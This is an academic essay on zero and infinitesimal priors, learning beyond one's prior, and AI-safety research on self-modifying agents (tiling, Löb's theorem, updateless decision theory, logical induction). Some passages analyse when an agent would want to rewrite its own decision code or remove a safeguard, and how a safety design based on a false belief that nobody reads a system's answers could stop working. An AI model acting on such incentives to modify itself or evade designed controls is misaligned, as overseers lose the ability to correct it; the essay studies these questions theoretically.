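Neth points out that AI agents can malfunction too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2017 model of how to make AI agents always defer to humans relies on information never having negative value.

Neth argues that agents should not be certain that they will conditionalise. Regularity requires this uncertainty, because failing to conditionalise is possible. Also, an agent that gave such failure probability zero, and did conditionalise, would remain certain of its own reliability even after learning that it had taken a drug that causes the gambler's fallacy.

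An infinitesimal doubt ε would satisfy regularity, and Ann's expected loss from looking at the irrelevant toss would also be infinitesimal, so any non-infinitesimal benefit would outweigh it. But evidence with an ordinary positive probability would leave the doubt infinitesimal. To learn from such evidence that its reasoning is unreliable, an agent must start with a doubt that isn't infinitesimal, and by Neth's theorem it should then sometimes refuse free evidence.

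## Successors that believe what the prior ruled out (1982 to 2025)

An agent that gives only an infinitesimal probability to its own unreliability cannot discover it from ordinary evidence. The same is true of every other hypothesis the agent has dismissed. Suppose a physician gives probability zero to H, the hypothesis that a bacterium causes her patients' stomach ulcers, but will give H a credence of 0.2 in ten years. By then she will have more experience and will consider more possible causes. Yet by her present credences, her later self will have gone wrong.

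### Why a zero is permanent

Conditionalising on evidence of positive probability can never raise H from zero, however many biopsies the physician collects. Uncertain evidence doesn't help either under Richard Jeffrey's rule, which covers someone who sees a blurred slide and shifts her credences in the cells E1, ..., En without becoming certain of any. Her new credence in H is the average of her old conditional credences P(H|Ei), weighted by her new credences in the cells. If every cell had positive probability, these conditional credences are all zero, so her new credence in H is also zero.

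Zeros also arise from learning. An agent that conditionalises on E gives probability zero to everything incompatible with E from then on. David Lewis accepted this and required regularity only of an agent's initial credences. In *Humility and Complexity*, Greco (2025) finds the restriction hard to justify, because an agent can foresee that it might become certain of something false. A physician who began with an open mind but became certain, because of a flawed study, that nothing can live in stomach acid is as unable to learn otherwise as one who never considered bacteria.

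An agent that gives H zero credence and satisfies the expectation form of Reflection must also give zero probability to taking H seriously later, however it revises its beliefs. If the agent gave probability d to reaching a credence of at least 0.2 in H, its expected later credence would be at least 0.2d. Reflection requires that expectation to equal its present credence, which is zero, so d must be zero.

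### Superconditioning

The physician's later self may have learned something that she cannot yet describe. In *Updating Subjective Probability*, Diaconis and Zabell (1982) describe a radio listener who thinks that either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud is about to read Shakespeare. Once she hears the voice, she thinks it is probably Olivier's, but she could not list the features that persuaded her. In another example, a surgeon has probabilities for the eight possible results of three operations, each a success or a failure. A colleague then reports that another hospital has performed the operation 100 times, with 80 successes. The report is clearly relevant, but the surgeon had not assigned a probability to what it describes.

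Diaconis and Zabell worked out when such a change could have come from conditionalising in a larger space of possibilities, a construction now known as superconditioning. Let P be the old credences and P* the new ones, over a countable list of possibilities w. The larger space has a probability function R and must meet two conditions:

- Each old possibility keeps its old probability, so R(w) = P(w).
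- Some event E has positive probability, and conditionalising on it gives the new credences, so R(w|E) = P*(w).

Such a space exists if and only if there is a finite number B such that, for every w,

P*(w) ≤ B × P(w).

The condition is necessary because R(E) × P*(w) is the probability of w and E together, which cannot exceed P(w), so the inequality holds with B = 1/R(E). It is also sufficient because, given a suitable B, we can split each possibility w into a part inside E, with probability P*(w)/B, and a part outside E, with the remaining probability. The inequality guarantees that this remainder is never negative.

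Suppose the listener's credence in Olivier rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The smallest suitable B is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so E can have a probability of 1/1.6 = 0.625. E contains all 0.5 of Olivier's probability and 0.125 from Gielgud's, so conditioning on E gives Olivier 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. E might stand for "the voice sounds like this", but the theorem requires only that such an event could exist.

No such event could take the physician from 0 to 0.2, because 0.2 is greater than B × 0 for every B. A richer vocabulary would not help her if what she learned had positive probability. A full conditional probability could allow the change only if the evidence also had probability zero.

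When there are finitely many possibilities, a change violates the condition only if it raises a probability from zero, but when there are infinitely many, a change can violate it even if every possibility starts with positive probability. Diaconis and Zabell point out that conditionalising can turn any geometric distribution into any Poisson distribution, but never the reverse. In a geometric distribution each number is less probable than the one before by a constant factor, while Poisson probabilities eventually fall much faster. Under a geometric distribution that starts at 0 and halves at each step, the number 10 is about 4,800 times as probable as under a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and the number 20 is about 3 trillion times as probable. No finite B is large enough for every number, so an agent with the Poisson distribution could never arrive at a successor with the geometric one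 by conditionalising.

*Superconditioning* (Huttegger 2024) extends the theorem from one new set of credences to a list of those the agent might adopt. A single larger space can represent all the possible changes if and only if the prior is a weighted average of the posteriors. Each posterior's weight is then the probability of the event that produces it. The physician's list can include a posterior with H at 0.2, but only with a weight of zero, so the representation places no constraint on what she should believe if she reaches that posterior.

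Huttegger treats the existence of such a space as necessary for rational learning. It is not sufficient, because the construction can also represent a shift to thoroughly unreliable opinions. If no such space exists, he concludes, at least to a first approximation, that the change of opinion is irrational. This conclusion seems too harsh on the later physician. Her change of mind does not fit her earlier credences, but those credences may be at fault.

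Another of Huttegger's results shows how this can happen. In a model of belief developed by Timothy Williamson and Sarah Moss, an agent's credences at any time come from an underlying prior and the evidence it has at that time. Suppose the physician's prior for H is 0.1, and the flawed study reduces her credence to zero. She later discovers the flaw and discards the study, and her remaining evidence supports a credence of 0.2. She cannot get the later credences by conditionalising the earlier ones, but both can come from the underlying prior. She therefore has a reason to defer if she judges her later self by that prior, but not if she judges it by her current credences, which treat the study as certainly correct.

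This defence has limits. Suppose every opinion she might have held after the study gave H probability zero, and every opinion she might hold later gives it at least 0.2. A bet that pays her 10 cents for certain but costs her a dollar if H is true then has an expected value of 10 cents under all the earlier opinions and an expected loss of at least 10 cents under all the later ones. Huttegger shows that two sets of opinions cannot share an underlying prior if some bet is uniformly favourable under one set and uniformly unfavourable under the other.

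### What an infinitesimal prior buys

If the physician instead gives H an infinitesimal probability ε, she can reach 0.2 by conditionalising, but only on evidence E whose probability is at most 5ε. The constant B must be at least 0.2/ε, which is infinite, so the change violates Diaconis and Zabell's condition as stated for real numbers but meets it if B may be a hyperreal. She can now also defer to her later self, in the sense that her present credence in H, supposing that she will learn E, is already 0.2.

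An infinitesimal prior lets her later self give H an ordinary credence, but it gives her present self no reason to pay any ordinary amount to prepare for that. Suppose she can store her patients' tissue samples for a dollar. They will be worth a million dollars to her later if a bacterium causes the ulcers, and nothing otherwise. Her later self, with a credence of 0.2, would value them at 200,000 dollars. Her present self values them at a million times ε dollars, which is less than a cent, so she throws them away. With an ordinary prior of one in 100,000, she would value them at 10 dollars and keep them.

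If finitely many pieces of evidence could raise H to 0.2 or more, their total probability is also at most 5ε, since together they cannot contain more of H's probability than there is. With infinitely many pieces this bound can fail, for the same reason that conglomerability fails in Pruss's version of Dubins's example. Suppose that procedure B has a prior of only ε, and that procedure A now gives each number the much smaller probability ε². After seeing the number n, the agent's credence in B is

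ε × 2^−n / (ε × 2^−n + (1 − ε) × ε²) = 2^−n / (2^−n + (1 − ε) × ε),

which is infinitely close to 1 for every ordinary n. Each number has a probability of only about ε × 2^−n, well within the limit for a single piece of evidence. Yet the agent is certain to see one of them, and so is certain to end up believing a hypothesis that it now considers almost impossible.

### Changing one's mind without learning a proposition

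Jeffrey thought that conditionalising was only one of many rational ways to change one's mind, a view he called radical probabilism. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, explains and defends it in *Radical Probabilism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The orthodox view assumes that an agent changes its beliefs only in response to observations, that it becomes certain of what it observes, and that its credences conditional on the observation stay the same. Jeffrey dropped all three assumptions. Demski follows him mainly because an agent can improve its beliefs just by thinking for longer. For instance, it might apply a rule of thumb to a large number and become fairly confident that the number is prime. The agent could not have planned this response in advance without doing the calculation.

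A radical probabilist does not trust every future belief. In Demski's example, the agent trusts beliefs that result from further thought, but not those that result from a psychedelic pill. It trusts the process of thinking, even though it may not be able to specify that process exactly. This seems a promising basis for deferring to a successor with more hypotheses, since the successor may have found the extra ones by thinking.

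Demski still keeps one restriction, which is that no update may raise a probability from zero. A betting argument partly explains why. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, treats credences as market prices and assumes nothing about how they change. Suppose apples cost 1 dollar today and oranges 3, and tomorrow an orange will cost 1 dollar and an apple either 1 or 2. A trader can make a sure profit by selling an orange today for delivery tomorrow, buying two apples and keeping the remaining dollar. Tomorrow she can always sell the apples for enough to buy the orange. Today's prices rule out such profits only if they are a combination of tomorrow's possible prices, with no negative weights. When the goods include bets on tomorrow's credences, the value form follows wherever it is defined, and so does the expectation form.

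Now suppose the physician gives H probability zero but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her credence will rise to 0.2. A bookmaker can take from her, for nothing, a ticket that pays a dollar if H is true. He also sells her, for 2 cents, a promise to pay her 20 cents if her credence rises. If it rises, he pays her the 20 cents and she uses it to buy back the ticket. If it does not, he returns the ticket for nothing. She loses 2 cents either way.

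As in van Fraassen's betting argument, the sure loss disappears if she gives the change probability zero, because the combination of tomorrow's prices can then give zero weight to the set in which H is priced at 0.2. Skyrms's argument therefore shows that she can't rationally expect the change while keeping her zero. It doesn't show that her later self would be irrational if the change surprised her, so Demski's restriction is stronger than the argument requires.

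Very small priors raise a similar issue. Demski quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on a hypothesis with a prior of 10^−100 and evidence that favours it by a factor of 10^10. Conditionalising would raise the probability only to about 10^−90. Yudkowsky would instead ask whether the evidence was weaker than it seemed and whether the prior had been too low. Demski presents radical probabilism as a framework that allows this.

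The agent cannot make such a jump in credence a standing policy, though, unless it also changes its prior. If the hypothesis is false, evidence that strong can have a probability of up to 10^−10. Suppose the agent assigns the evidence that probability and expects to respond with a credence of 0.2. Its expected later credence is then at least 2 × 10^−11, so its present credence should be at least that high, not 10^−100. Radical probabilism can allow a change of mind that the agent did not foresee, but it does not let the agent plan for a successor's higher credence while still treating the hypothesis as practically impossible.

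### Near-substitutes for the missing hypothesis

A zero prior can sometimes matter less in practice than these results suggest. An agent that gave probability zero to the assassination of President Kennedy would have sent the guards home if it had been in charge of his security in Dallas. After the shooting, it would conclude that the films were fakes and that the body belonged to a double. But its attempts to expose the conspiracy would keep failing, and it would learn to expect each new document to support the official account. Eventually it might decide that Lee Harvey Oswald missed and that the president's head exploded at the same moment from unrelated natural causes. Its predictions about the future would then be almost the same as everyone else's.

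The agent has conditionalised throughout. It could not raise the probability of H, but it could raise that of a substitute, H', which makes nearly the same predictions and had a tiny positive prior. If H' starts at 10^−12 and each new piece of evidence is twice as likely under H' as under all the agent's other explanations, the odds are about even after 40 pieces and about 1,100 to 1 in favour of H' after 50.

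On many questions, such an agent can defer to a successor that believes H. The successor's credence in H violates Diaconis and Zabell's condition, but its credences about future observations may satisfy it, because the agent already gives those observations positive probability through H'. The agent can therefore let the successor decide bets on what the next document will show. This is local trust in Herrmann's sense, and it does not extend to questions on which H and H' differ, such as whether Oswald committed murder or only attempted it. The substitute, H', also comes too late to help with the guards, and an agent whose other hypotheses are too few or too rigid may have no substitute.

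The example is relevant to a proposal for making AI systems safer, in which designers would make a system certain that nobody will ever read its answers, so that it has no reason to use them to influence people. If someone does read an answer and the system keeps learning, it may find another explanation for what happens next and plan accordingly. Such a false belief may therefore not control the system for long, though the designers could reset the system after each answer.

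### Hypotheses the agent has not thought of

An agent could try to avoid all these difficulties by giving every coherent hypothesis a positive probability from the start. Greco argues that only a logically omniscient agent, one that sees every consequence of its beliefs, could do so. His objection applies even without infinite lotteries, because there are too many coherent hypotheses for a limited mind to track. Cooper proved in 1990 that exact Bayesian calculation is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Approximate methods work well on problems of moderate size, but only after someone has chosen the problem.

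Greco therefore divides reasoning into two stages. A person first builds a simplified model of the decision, which Leonard Savage called a small world, and then calculates with it. A poker player's model covers the 52 standard cards and omits the possibility that her opponent holds a countess of clovers. Greco insists that omitting this possibility gives it a probability of zero, because the probabilities of the listed possibilities must add up to 1, leaving nothing for "none of the above". On his view, an open-minded person is willing to build a new model when the old one fails.

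If he is right, the physician should expect that she cannot reach her best successors by conditionalising. Her trust in them has to depend on how well she thinks they will build models. But Greco admits that nobody yet has a good account of how people build models, or of when they should start again. He considers requiring that for every coherent hypothesis with probability zero, some circumstance would lead the agent to reconsider it. He finds the idea promising but does not endorse it, since an agent with a good way of choosing models might still never reconsider some hypotheses. Without a good account of model-building, it is hard to distinguish a successor that has found a better model from one that has become confused.

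A catch-all hypothesis helps somewhat. Suppose the physician gives a probability of 0.01 to "some cause I have not thought of". If her later self gives 0.2 to a bacterium that fits this description, the change requires a B of 20, and evidence with a probability of up to 0.05 could have produced it. She can now anticipate becoming this later self and give it real weight in her plans.

Greco objects that if the catch-all is true, nobody can say how likely any observation is or what any act would be worth. He adds that a model with a catch-all still rules things out. For example, a poker player may allow for strange cards and yet treat it as certain that calling a bet with the better hand will win money, although her opponent might get angry and shoot her. Both points are right, and the first prevents the physician from calculating what her tissue samples are worth. But to leave a decision to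 her later self, she needs only some reason to think that she may discover a new cause and that she will then choose better than she could now.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), suggest where such a reason might come from. They study awareness growth, in which an agent becomes aware of possibilities it had never considered. The agent cannot control what it is unaware of, and each discovery is a surprise, but people apparently learn which situations are likely to produce such surprises. A physician entering a new field of medicine can expect to hear of diseases she cannot now name, and she may know that such discoveries have improved her diagnoses in the past.

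It is less clear how her other credences should change. One proposal, Reverse Bayesianism, requires the ratios between her old credences to stay the same. If she had given stress 0.6 and diet 0.4, and now gives a bacterium 0.2, the old causes fall to 0.48 and 0.32. She and her later self would then agree about whether stress or diet is to blame, supposing that one of them is, so she could defer to her later self on that question. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that the general version of this rule gives wrong results and that no plausible restriction repairs it. According to *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, the arguments that support the same response to new evidence support several different rules for new possibilities, some too weak and others too strong. The physician therefore has much less basis for predicting her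 later self's opinions, even about causes she already knows.

This uncertainty matters most if she can bind her later self. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* discusses agents that commit early to a policy and keep to it whatever they learn. It illustrates the problem with a game of Chicken in which one player can perfectly predict the other. It suggests that an agent should plausibly be able to revisit its commitments if it discovers better principles for choosing a prior. An agent that gives H an infinitesimal probability, and has no catch-all, would accept one cent to give up its successor's right to act on H. If it put even 1 per cent of its credence on causes it has not thought of, it would have a reason to keep that right.

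## Self-modifying agents and trust in successors (2013 to 2026)

A computer program with access to its own code could bind its future self more firmly than a person can, by rewriting the part that will make a later decision. Researchers in AI safety ask when such an agent would choose to leave that part unchanged. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The question of which agents do this became known as the tiling problem.

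In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent trusts a later self if, given the opportunity to modify it, the agent would not prefer to do so. A set of properties tiles if earlier selves trust later ones. This definition of trust resembles Dorst and colleagues' idea that deferring to an adviser means preferring to let the adviser choose. Trust is always relative to a list of possible modifications, so an agent that does not want to make small changes to its later self may still want to make a large one.

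The question matters for AI safety because a safeguard does little good if the system has a motive to remove it. Demski and colleagues also apply the definition to people deciding whether to rely on an AI system, and to AI systems deciding whether to let people modify them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats tools, successors and later selves together, on the grounds that an agent's future self is another part of its environment.

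### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

The early work concerned agents that act only on proof. Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and takes an action only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It considers handing control to a faster successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. It cannot work out all the successor's actions in advance, so it needs a general argument that they will be safe. The argument is that the successor will act only when it has proved from T that the action is safe, and whatever T proves is true, so everything the successor does will be safe.

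The agent cannot prove the second premise. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves "if Q is provable, then Q", T also proves Q itself. Let Q be the statement that opening a certain valve is safe. If the agent could prove that Q is true if it is provable, it could prove Q without inspecting the valve, even if opening it would cause an explosion. An agent whose axioms are true therefore cannot prove in advance that its successor's proofs about dangerous actions would be reliable.

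To see why the theorem holds, write □X for "T proves X", and suppose T proves □Q → Q. One can construct a self-referential sentence L equivalent to □L → Q.

- If T proves L, it proves □L → Q. It also proves □L, because T can verify its own proofs. So it proves Q.
- T can carry out this reasoning itself, which gives □L → □Q. With the assumption □Q → Q, this gives □L → Q.
- That last statement is equivalent to L, so T has proved L. It can now prove □L, and hence Q.

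*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the same difficulty affects standard logics of knowledge and belief once they include self-referential sentences. In S4 and S5, whatever an agent knows is true, so Löb's theorem would make every statement provable. In KD45, a common logic of belief, the agent never believes a contradiction, and this is enough for Löb's theorem to make a contradiction provable. The paper offers two logics that avoid the problem.

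An agent could instead hand over to a successor with weaker axioms, since a stronger system can often prove a weaker one reliable. But each later successor would then have to be weaker still. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses these constructions and suggests the more modest option of letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

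*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) revives the idea of having the first agent prove only that safety proofs will exist in the future, not safety itself. The agent then avoids having to infer that a statement is true because it is provable, but if it wants its plant to be safe, it still has to accept a future proof as good enough.

### Reasoning about one's own probabilities

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. If T is consistent, it cannot prove that it will never prove a contradiction. But an agent can know that it gives every contradiction a probability near zero. For any contradiction F, the agent can then prove "if my credence in F is at least 0.9, then F is true", because it knows its credence in F is much lower. A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would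 let it prove F, so no such theorem can hold.

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had just found a way for an agent to have credences about its own credences without contradiction. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the result as a loophole in a 1936 theorem of Alfred Tarski, by which a sufficiently expressive language cannot define its own notion of truth. Write P(φ) for the agent's credence in a sentence φ, and P('φ') for the term the agent itself uses for that credence. Their reflection principle is that, for all rational numbers a and b,

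if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

An agent with credence 0.7 in rain is certain that its credence lies between 0.69 and 0.71, or within any other interval around 0.7, but it need not be certain that its credence is exactly 0.7.

This small allowance prevents a paradox. Let G be the sentence "my credence in G is below 1". If the agent's credence in G were below 1, the principle would make the agent certain of this, and therefore certain of G. So its credence in G must be 1. The principle then makes the agent certain that this credence is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. Since the agent is certain of G, it is also certain that the credence is below 1.

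No real number satisfies all these conditions. For each integer, the agent is certain that 1/(1 − P('G')) is larger, which is the same pattern as in de Finetti's lottery. Its credences are still finitely additive and logically consistent, since first-order axioms cannot exclude a number that falls short of 1 by an infinitesimal. But they violate Howson's C-minus rule, which requires an agent that is certain of each of countably many statements to be certain that all of them are true together.

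The discovery alone did not solve the tiling problem. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a solution would also need a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

### Why conditioning cannot supply self-trust

An agent that fully trusted its own reasoning would satisfy the reflection principle and also believe that it does. Let R be the statement that the agent's credences are coherent (they obey the rules of probability and give every theorem probability 1) and satisfy the principle for every sentence and every interval. If R is true, the agent's credence in R must be zero.

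A short proof uses the sentence G. Suppose that R is true and that the agent's credence in G is below 1. By R, the agent is certain that its credence in G is below 1, which is equivalent to G. Its credence in G is therefore 1, which contradicts the supposition. So if R is true, the agent's credence in G is 1 and G is false. This conclusion is a theorem, so the agent is certain that R and G are not both true. It is also certain of G, so it must give R probability zero.

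Researchers had hoped to build an agent that began with some positive credence in its own reflection principle, R, and became more confident by repeated conditioning. The proof rules this out because the agent's credence in R must be zero, and evidence with positive probability cannot raise a credence from zero. The ratio formula does not define credences conditional on R either. The physician who gave no credence to a bacterial cause of ulcers could have given it some, but any positive prior for R would be inconsistent with the agent's other credences. The result also limits Briggs's Qualified Reflection, which assumes that an agent knows its own present credences, because an agent that can form sentences like G cannot know all its credences exactly.

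### Updateless decision theory

The agent in Demski and colleagues' work compares the expected utility of modifying itself with that of leaving itself unchanged. It does not have to prove that its successor is safe. It follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent judges its options by its prior even after it has seen evidence, and chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

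In a standard example, Omega, a perfect predictor of the agent, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent 100 dollars, provided the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads refuses to pay, because it no longer gains anything by paying. Under the prior, however, being willing to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 dollars, so an updateless agent pays. This agent already does what it would have wanted to commit itself to doing, so it seems to have no reason to bind its later self.

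Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time. On observing o, the agent picks the action a with the highest value of

E(u | my response to o is a),

where u is utility and the expectation uses the prior. UDT 1.1 instead chooses a whole policy, which is a rule that assigns a response to every possible observation.

The two versions can differ when an agent must coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It knows each time which press it is making. It receives 10 dollars for pressing green twice, 5 dollars for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 selects green both times. Under UDT 1.0, the choice depends on the probability q that the agent will press red on the other occasion. The expected payoff is 5q dollars for red and 10(1 − q) dollars for green, so the agent presses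 red if q is above 2/3.

Demski and colleagues mark some actions as self-modifying and list the responses that each one changes. Each such action has a harmless look-alike. For example, a robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron could also just pretend to do so. To turn a policy that includes self-modification into its "effective policy", one replaces each self-modifying action with its look-alike and writes the changed responses directly into the policy. The effective policy produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification.

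### Three theorems

The first theorem is that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming Policy Fairness. Policy Fairness means that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective policy. Without some assumption of this kind, the environment could penalize agents for leaving themselves unchanged. The theorem follows immediately, because a self-modifying policy has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which contains no self-modification.

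Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every response, so no earlier self has to trust a later one. They want a result that respects Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean Principle", the idea that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict. UDT 1.0 is more suitable because the agent considers one response while still uncertain about the others.

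But an agent that follows UDT 1.0 and expects to press red twice would like to turn itself into one that follows UDT 1.1. The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming Policy Coordination, which says that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its responses, judged singly, is at least as good as the agent's response to the same observation. Under Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The agent's effective policy is as good as its actual one, so by Policy Coordination each response in the effective policy, including the harmless look-alikes, is at least as good as the response it replaces. Demski and colleagues object to their own theorem on the grounds that Policy Coordination amounts to assuming that the agent believes its decisions are good.

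Their third theorem derives this trust from the agent's knowledge of how it decides. It assumes Limited Self-Modification, which means that each self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation and cannot force any further self-modification. The proof has four steps and considers such an action, taken at observation o, that would force a response at another observation o'.

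- By Fine-Grained Fairness, the action is worth as much as its look-alike would be if the agent were going to give the forced response anyway. This is no more than the value of the best available pair of responses to o and o', where the response to o is not self-modifying.
- By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent can expect at least that much if it knows only that its response to o' will be the one belonging to the best pair, without knowing which response that is.
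- By Action Coordination, the agent is certain that the response to o' that looks best when judged singly is the one belonging to the best pair.
- By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is certain that it will choose the response that looks best when judged singly. The condition in the previous steps therefore tells it nothing new, and some ordinary action at o is worth at least as much as modifying itself.

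This agent trusts its later self without predicting what that self will do. But Demski and colleagues point out that Faith in Joint Argmax is very strong. It resembles knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it. The agent must also reason about its own expectations, and the framework of Christiano and colleagues allows this but is not computable. Demski and colleagues describe all three proofs as sketches.

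### When the later self faces Dubins's agent's choice

The following example applies Demski and colleagues' definitions to infinite lotteries, which they do not discuss. Suppose the agent in Dubins's example will see the number and then bet on procedure A or B, winning a dollar if it is right. Assume that its response to one number gives it no information about its responses to others.

Under UDT 1.0, the agent chooses its response to each number n separately, and that response matters only if n appears. Betting on B in response to n adds P(B and n) = 2^−(n+1) to its overall chance of winning, while betting on A adds P(A and n) = 0. The agent therefore bets on B whatever the number is, and wins with probability 1/2. An agent that conditionalises would do the same, so judging by the prior brings no benefit.

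Now suppose that the agent can rewrite some of its responses before the number appears.

| Responses changed from B to A | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| 11 only | 0.49976 |
| 11 to 1,000,000,000 | 0.49951 |
| 11 and all larger numbers | 0.99951 |
| 21 and all larger numbers | 0.9999995 |

Changing finitely many responses always makes the agent worse off, because procedure A has probability zero of producing any of those numbers. But the agent becomes much better off if it changes every response beyond a cut-off, as Howson showed in discussing de Finetti's betting strategy. Policy Coordination fails because the policy with a cut-off of 10 is far better than the agent's own, yet that policy's response to the number 11 is worse when judged by itself. The second theorem does not apply, and its conclusion is false here, since the agent would pay almost 50 cents to rewrite all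 its responses to numbers above 10.

The third theorem applies if each rewriting changes only one response. B is the best response to every number, however the agent responds to the others, so the assumptions about coordination hold. The theorem's conclusion is also true, since the agent does not want to change any single response. But the conclusion is misleading about how far the agent trusts its later self, because the agent has a motive to make a larger change. Limited Self-Modification excludes that change, and so would a limit of a billion responses.

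Such a limit is hard to justify for software. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that a real agent would edit its source code, not individual responses. Replacing "bet on B" with "bet on B up to 10 and on A above it" would take one line and change infinitely many responses.

They expect that a better theorem could relax the limit a good deal. They think some restriction would remain for agents that learn, because an agent cannot observe in finite time the consequences of permanently changing infinitely many responses. This reason seems weaker if the bet recurs. Over 20 independent rounds, an agent with a cut-off of 10 has a 99 per cent chance of winning every time, by its own prior, while an unmodified agent expects to win about ten times. The difference would be obvious by the time the agent had used a few of its changed responses.

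UDT 1.1 does not solve the problem either, because there is no best policy, just as there is no best cut-off. Any policy that wins more than half the time must bet on A for infinitely many numbers, and switching one of these bets to B always improves the policy slightly. The first theorem remains true, but the agent would have to settle for a policy within, say, a thousandth of certain success, such as a cut-off of 10.

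Even then, it would have to evaluate infinite policies. Demski and colleagues prefer UDT 1.0 because they want to avoid conditioning on these. An agent that is unsure of each of its responses may well give every complete infinite policy probability zero. If it considers its responses to different numbers independent, and either response to each number equally likely, the probability that it follows a particular policy for the first n numbers is 2^−n, which tends to zero. The version of UDT that could recognise a good cut-off therefore relies on expectations that the ratio formula does not define.

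None of this happens with countably additive credences. A policy's chance of winning is then the sum of what each response contributes, so choosing the best response to each number also gives the best policy. For example, if procedure A has a million tickets, UDT 1.0 bets on B for numbers up to 19 and on A from 20 onwards, and it would gain nothing by rewriting itself. Infinitesimal probabilities don't remove the difficulty, because if each number has probability ε under A, switching the response to n from B to A changes the chance of winning by ε/2 − 2^−(n+1), which is still negative for every ordinary n.

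### Actions the agent is certain not to take

UDT 1.0 also runs into probability zero when there are only finitely many possible observations, all of them ordinary. To compare two actions, the agent needs its expected utility given each. If it is certain that it will bet on B when it sees 11, then betting on A when it sees 11 has probability zero, and its expected utility given that bet is undefined. Knowledge of Decision Procedure makes this hard to avoid, because an agent that is certain it will choose the best action, and can work out which action is best, is certain it will not choose any other.

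*Coherent Care*, an essay written to prepare for a further tiling theorem, considers three remedies for evidential decision theory, which relies on the same kind of expectation.

The agent could refuse to take any action to which it gives probability zero. But its beliefs could then force it into any action, and an unlucky prior could rule out a good action for no reason. The essay treats this as a real defect because learning agents have a similar problem. An agent that wrongly thinks an action would be catastrophic will avoid it, and so never find out that it is safe.

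Another remedy is to assume that the agent takes every action with at least some small probability (a "trembling hand"), and to let that probability tend to zero. In Dubins's example, this makes all the comparisons well defined without changing their results. Betting on B at 11 is still better by 1/4,096, and the agent has the same motive to rewrite its responses above 10. Alternatively, one could require the agent's credences to be accurate only about matters other than its own actions, so that it can give positive probability to actions it will not take.

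An updateless agent faces a separate difficulty even when every action has positive probability. It needs to suppose "if I observe o, I do a" without supposing that it will observe o. *Conditioning on Conditionals* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives an example with two possible observations and two possible actions, where each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. If the agent supposes that it would respond to the first observation with the first action, and does so by ruling out the combination of the first observation with the second action, the remaining three combinations have probability 1/3 each. The probability of the first observation then falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though choosing how to respond to an observation should not make it less likely.

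Garrabrant instead proposes taking, for each number x below 1, the distribution closest to the agent's prior among those that give the first action probability x after the first observation, and then letting x tend to 1. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for distributions P and Q is the sum of P(i) × log(P(i)/Q(i)) over all possibilities i. In the example, the first observation keeps its probability of 1/2, but the first action now always follows it, and the two combinations with the second observation stay at 1/4 each. He notes that an agent that reasons this way believes it can never affect what it observes. This seems wrong when a predictor such as Omega decides what to show the agent by predicting how it would respond.

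His method preserves the agent's credences about utility given both the observation and the action. If the agent was certain not to take that action after that observation, the ratio formula does not define these credences, and every assignment of utilities to the action gives the same divergence. The method therefore does not supply the missing expectations for actions of probability zero.

### Logical induction

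An agent that has not finished its calculations may be uncertain about its own choices, which would keep their probabilities above zero. It would need credences about mathematical facts it has not worked out, such as a probability of 0.1 that the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7. Bayesian theory normally assumes that an agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, so it gives no guidance on how to set these credences.

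In 2016 Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed logical induction, which treats an agent's credences as prices in a market for sentences. It requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The usual Dutch book test is stricter, because it lets a bookmaker exploit any mathematical fact the agent has overlooked. The prices may start out almost arbitrary and improve as the agent thinks.

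Unlike an agent that conditionalises, a logical inductor can assign a claim probability zero and later raise it. It can make finitely many such mistakes, but not in a pattern that an efficient trader could predict and exploit for ever.

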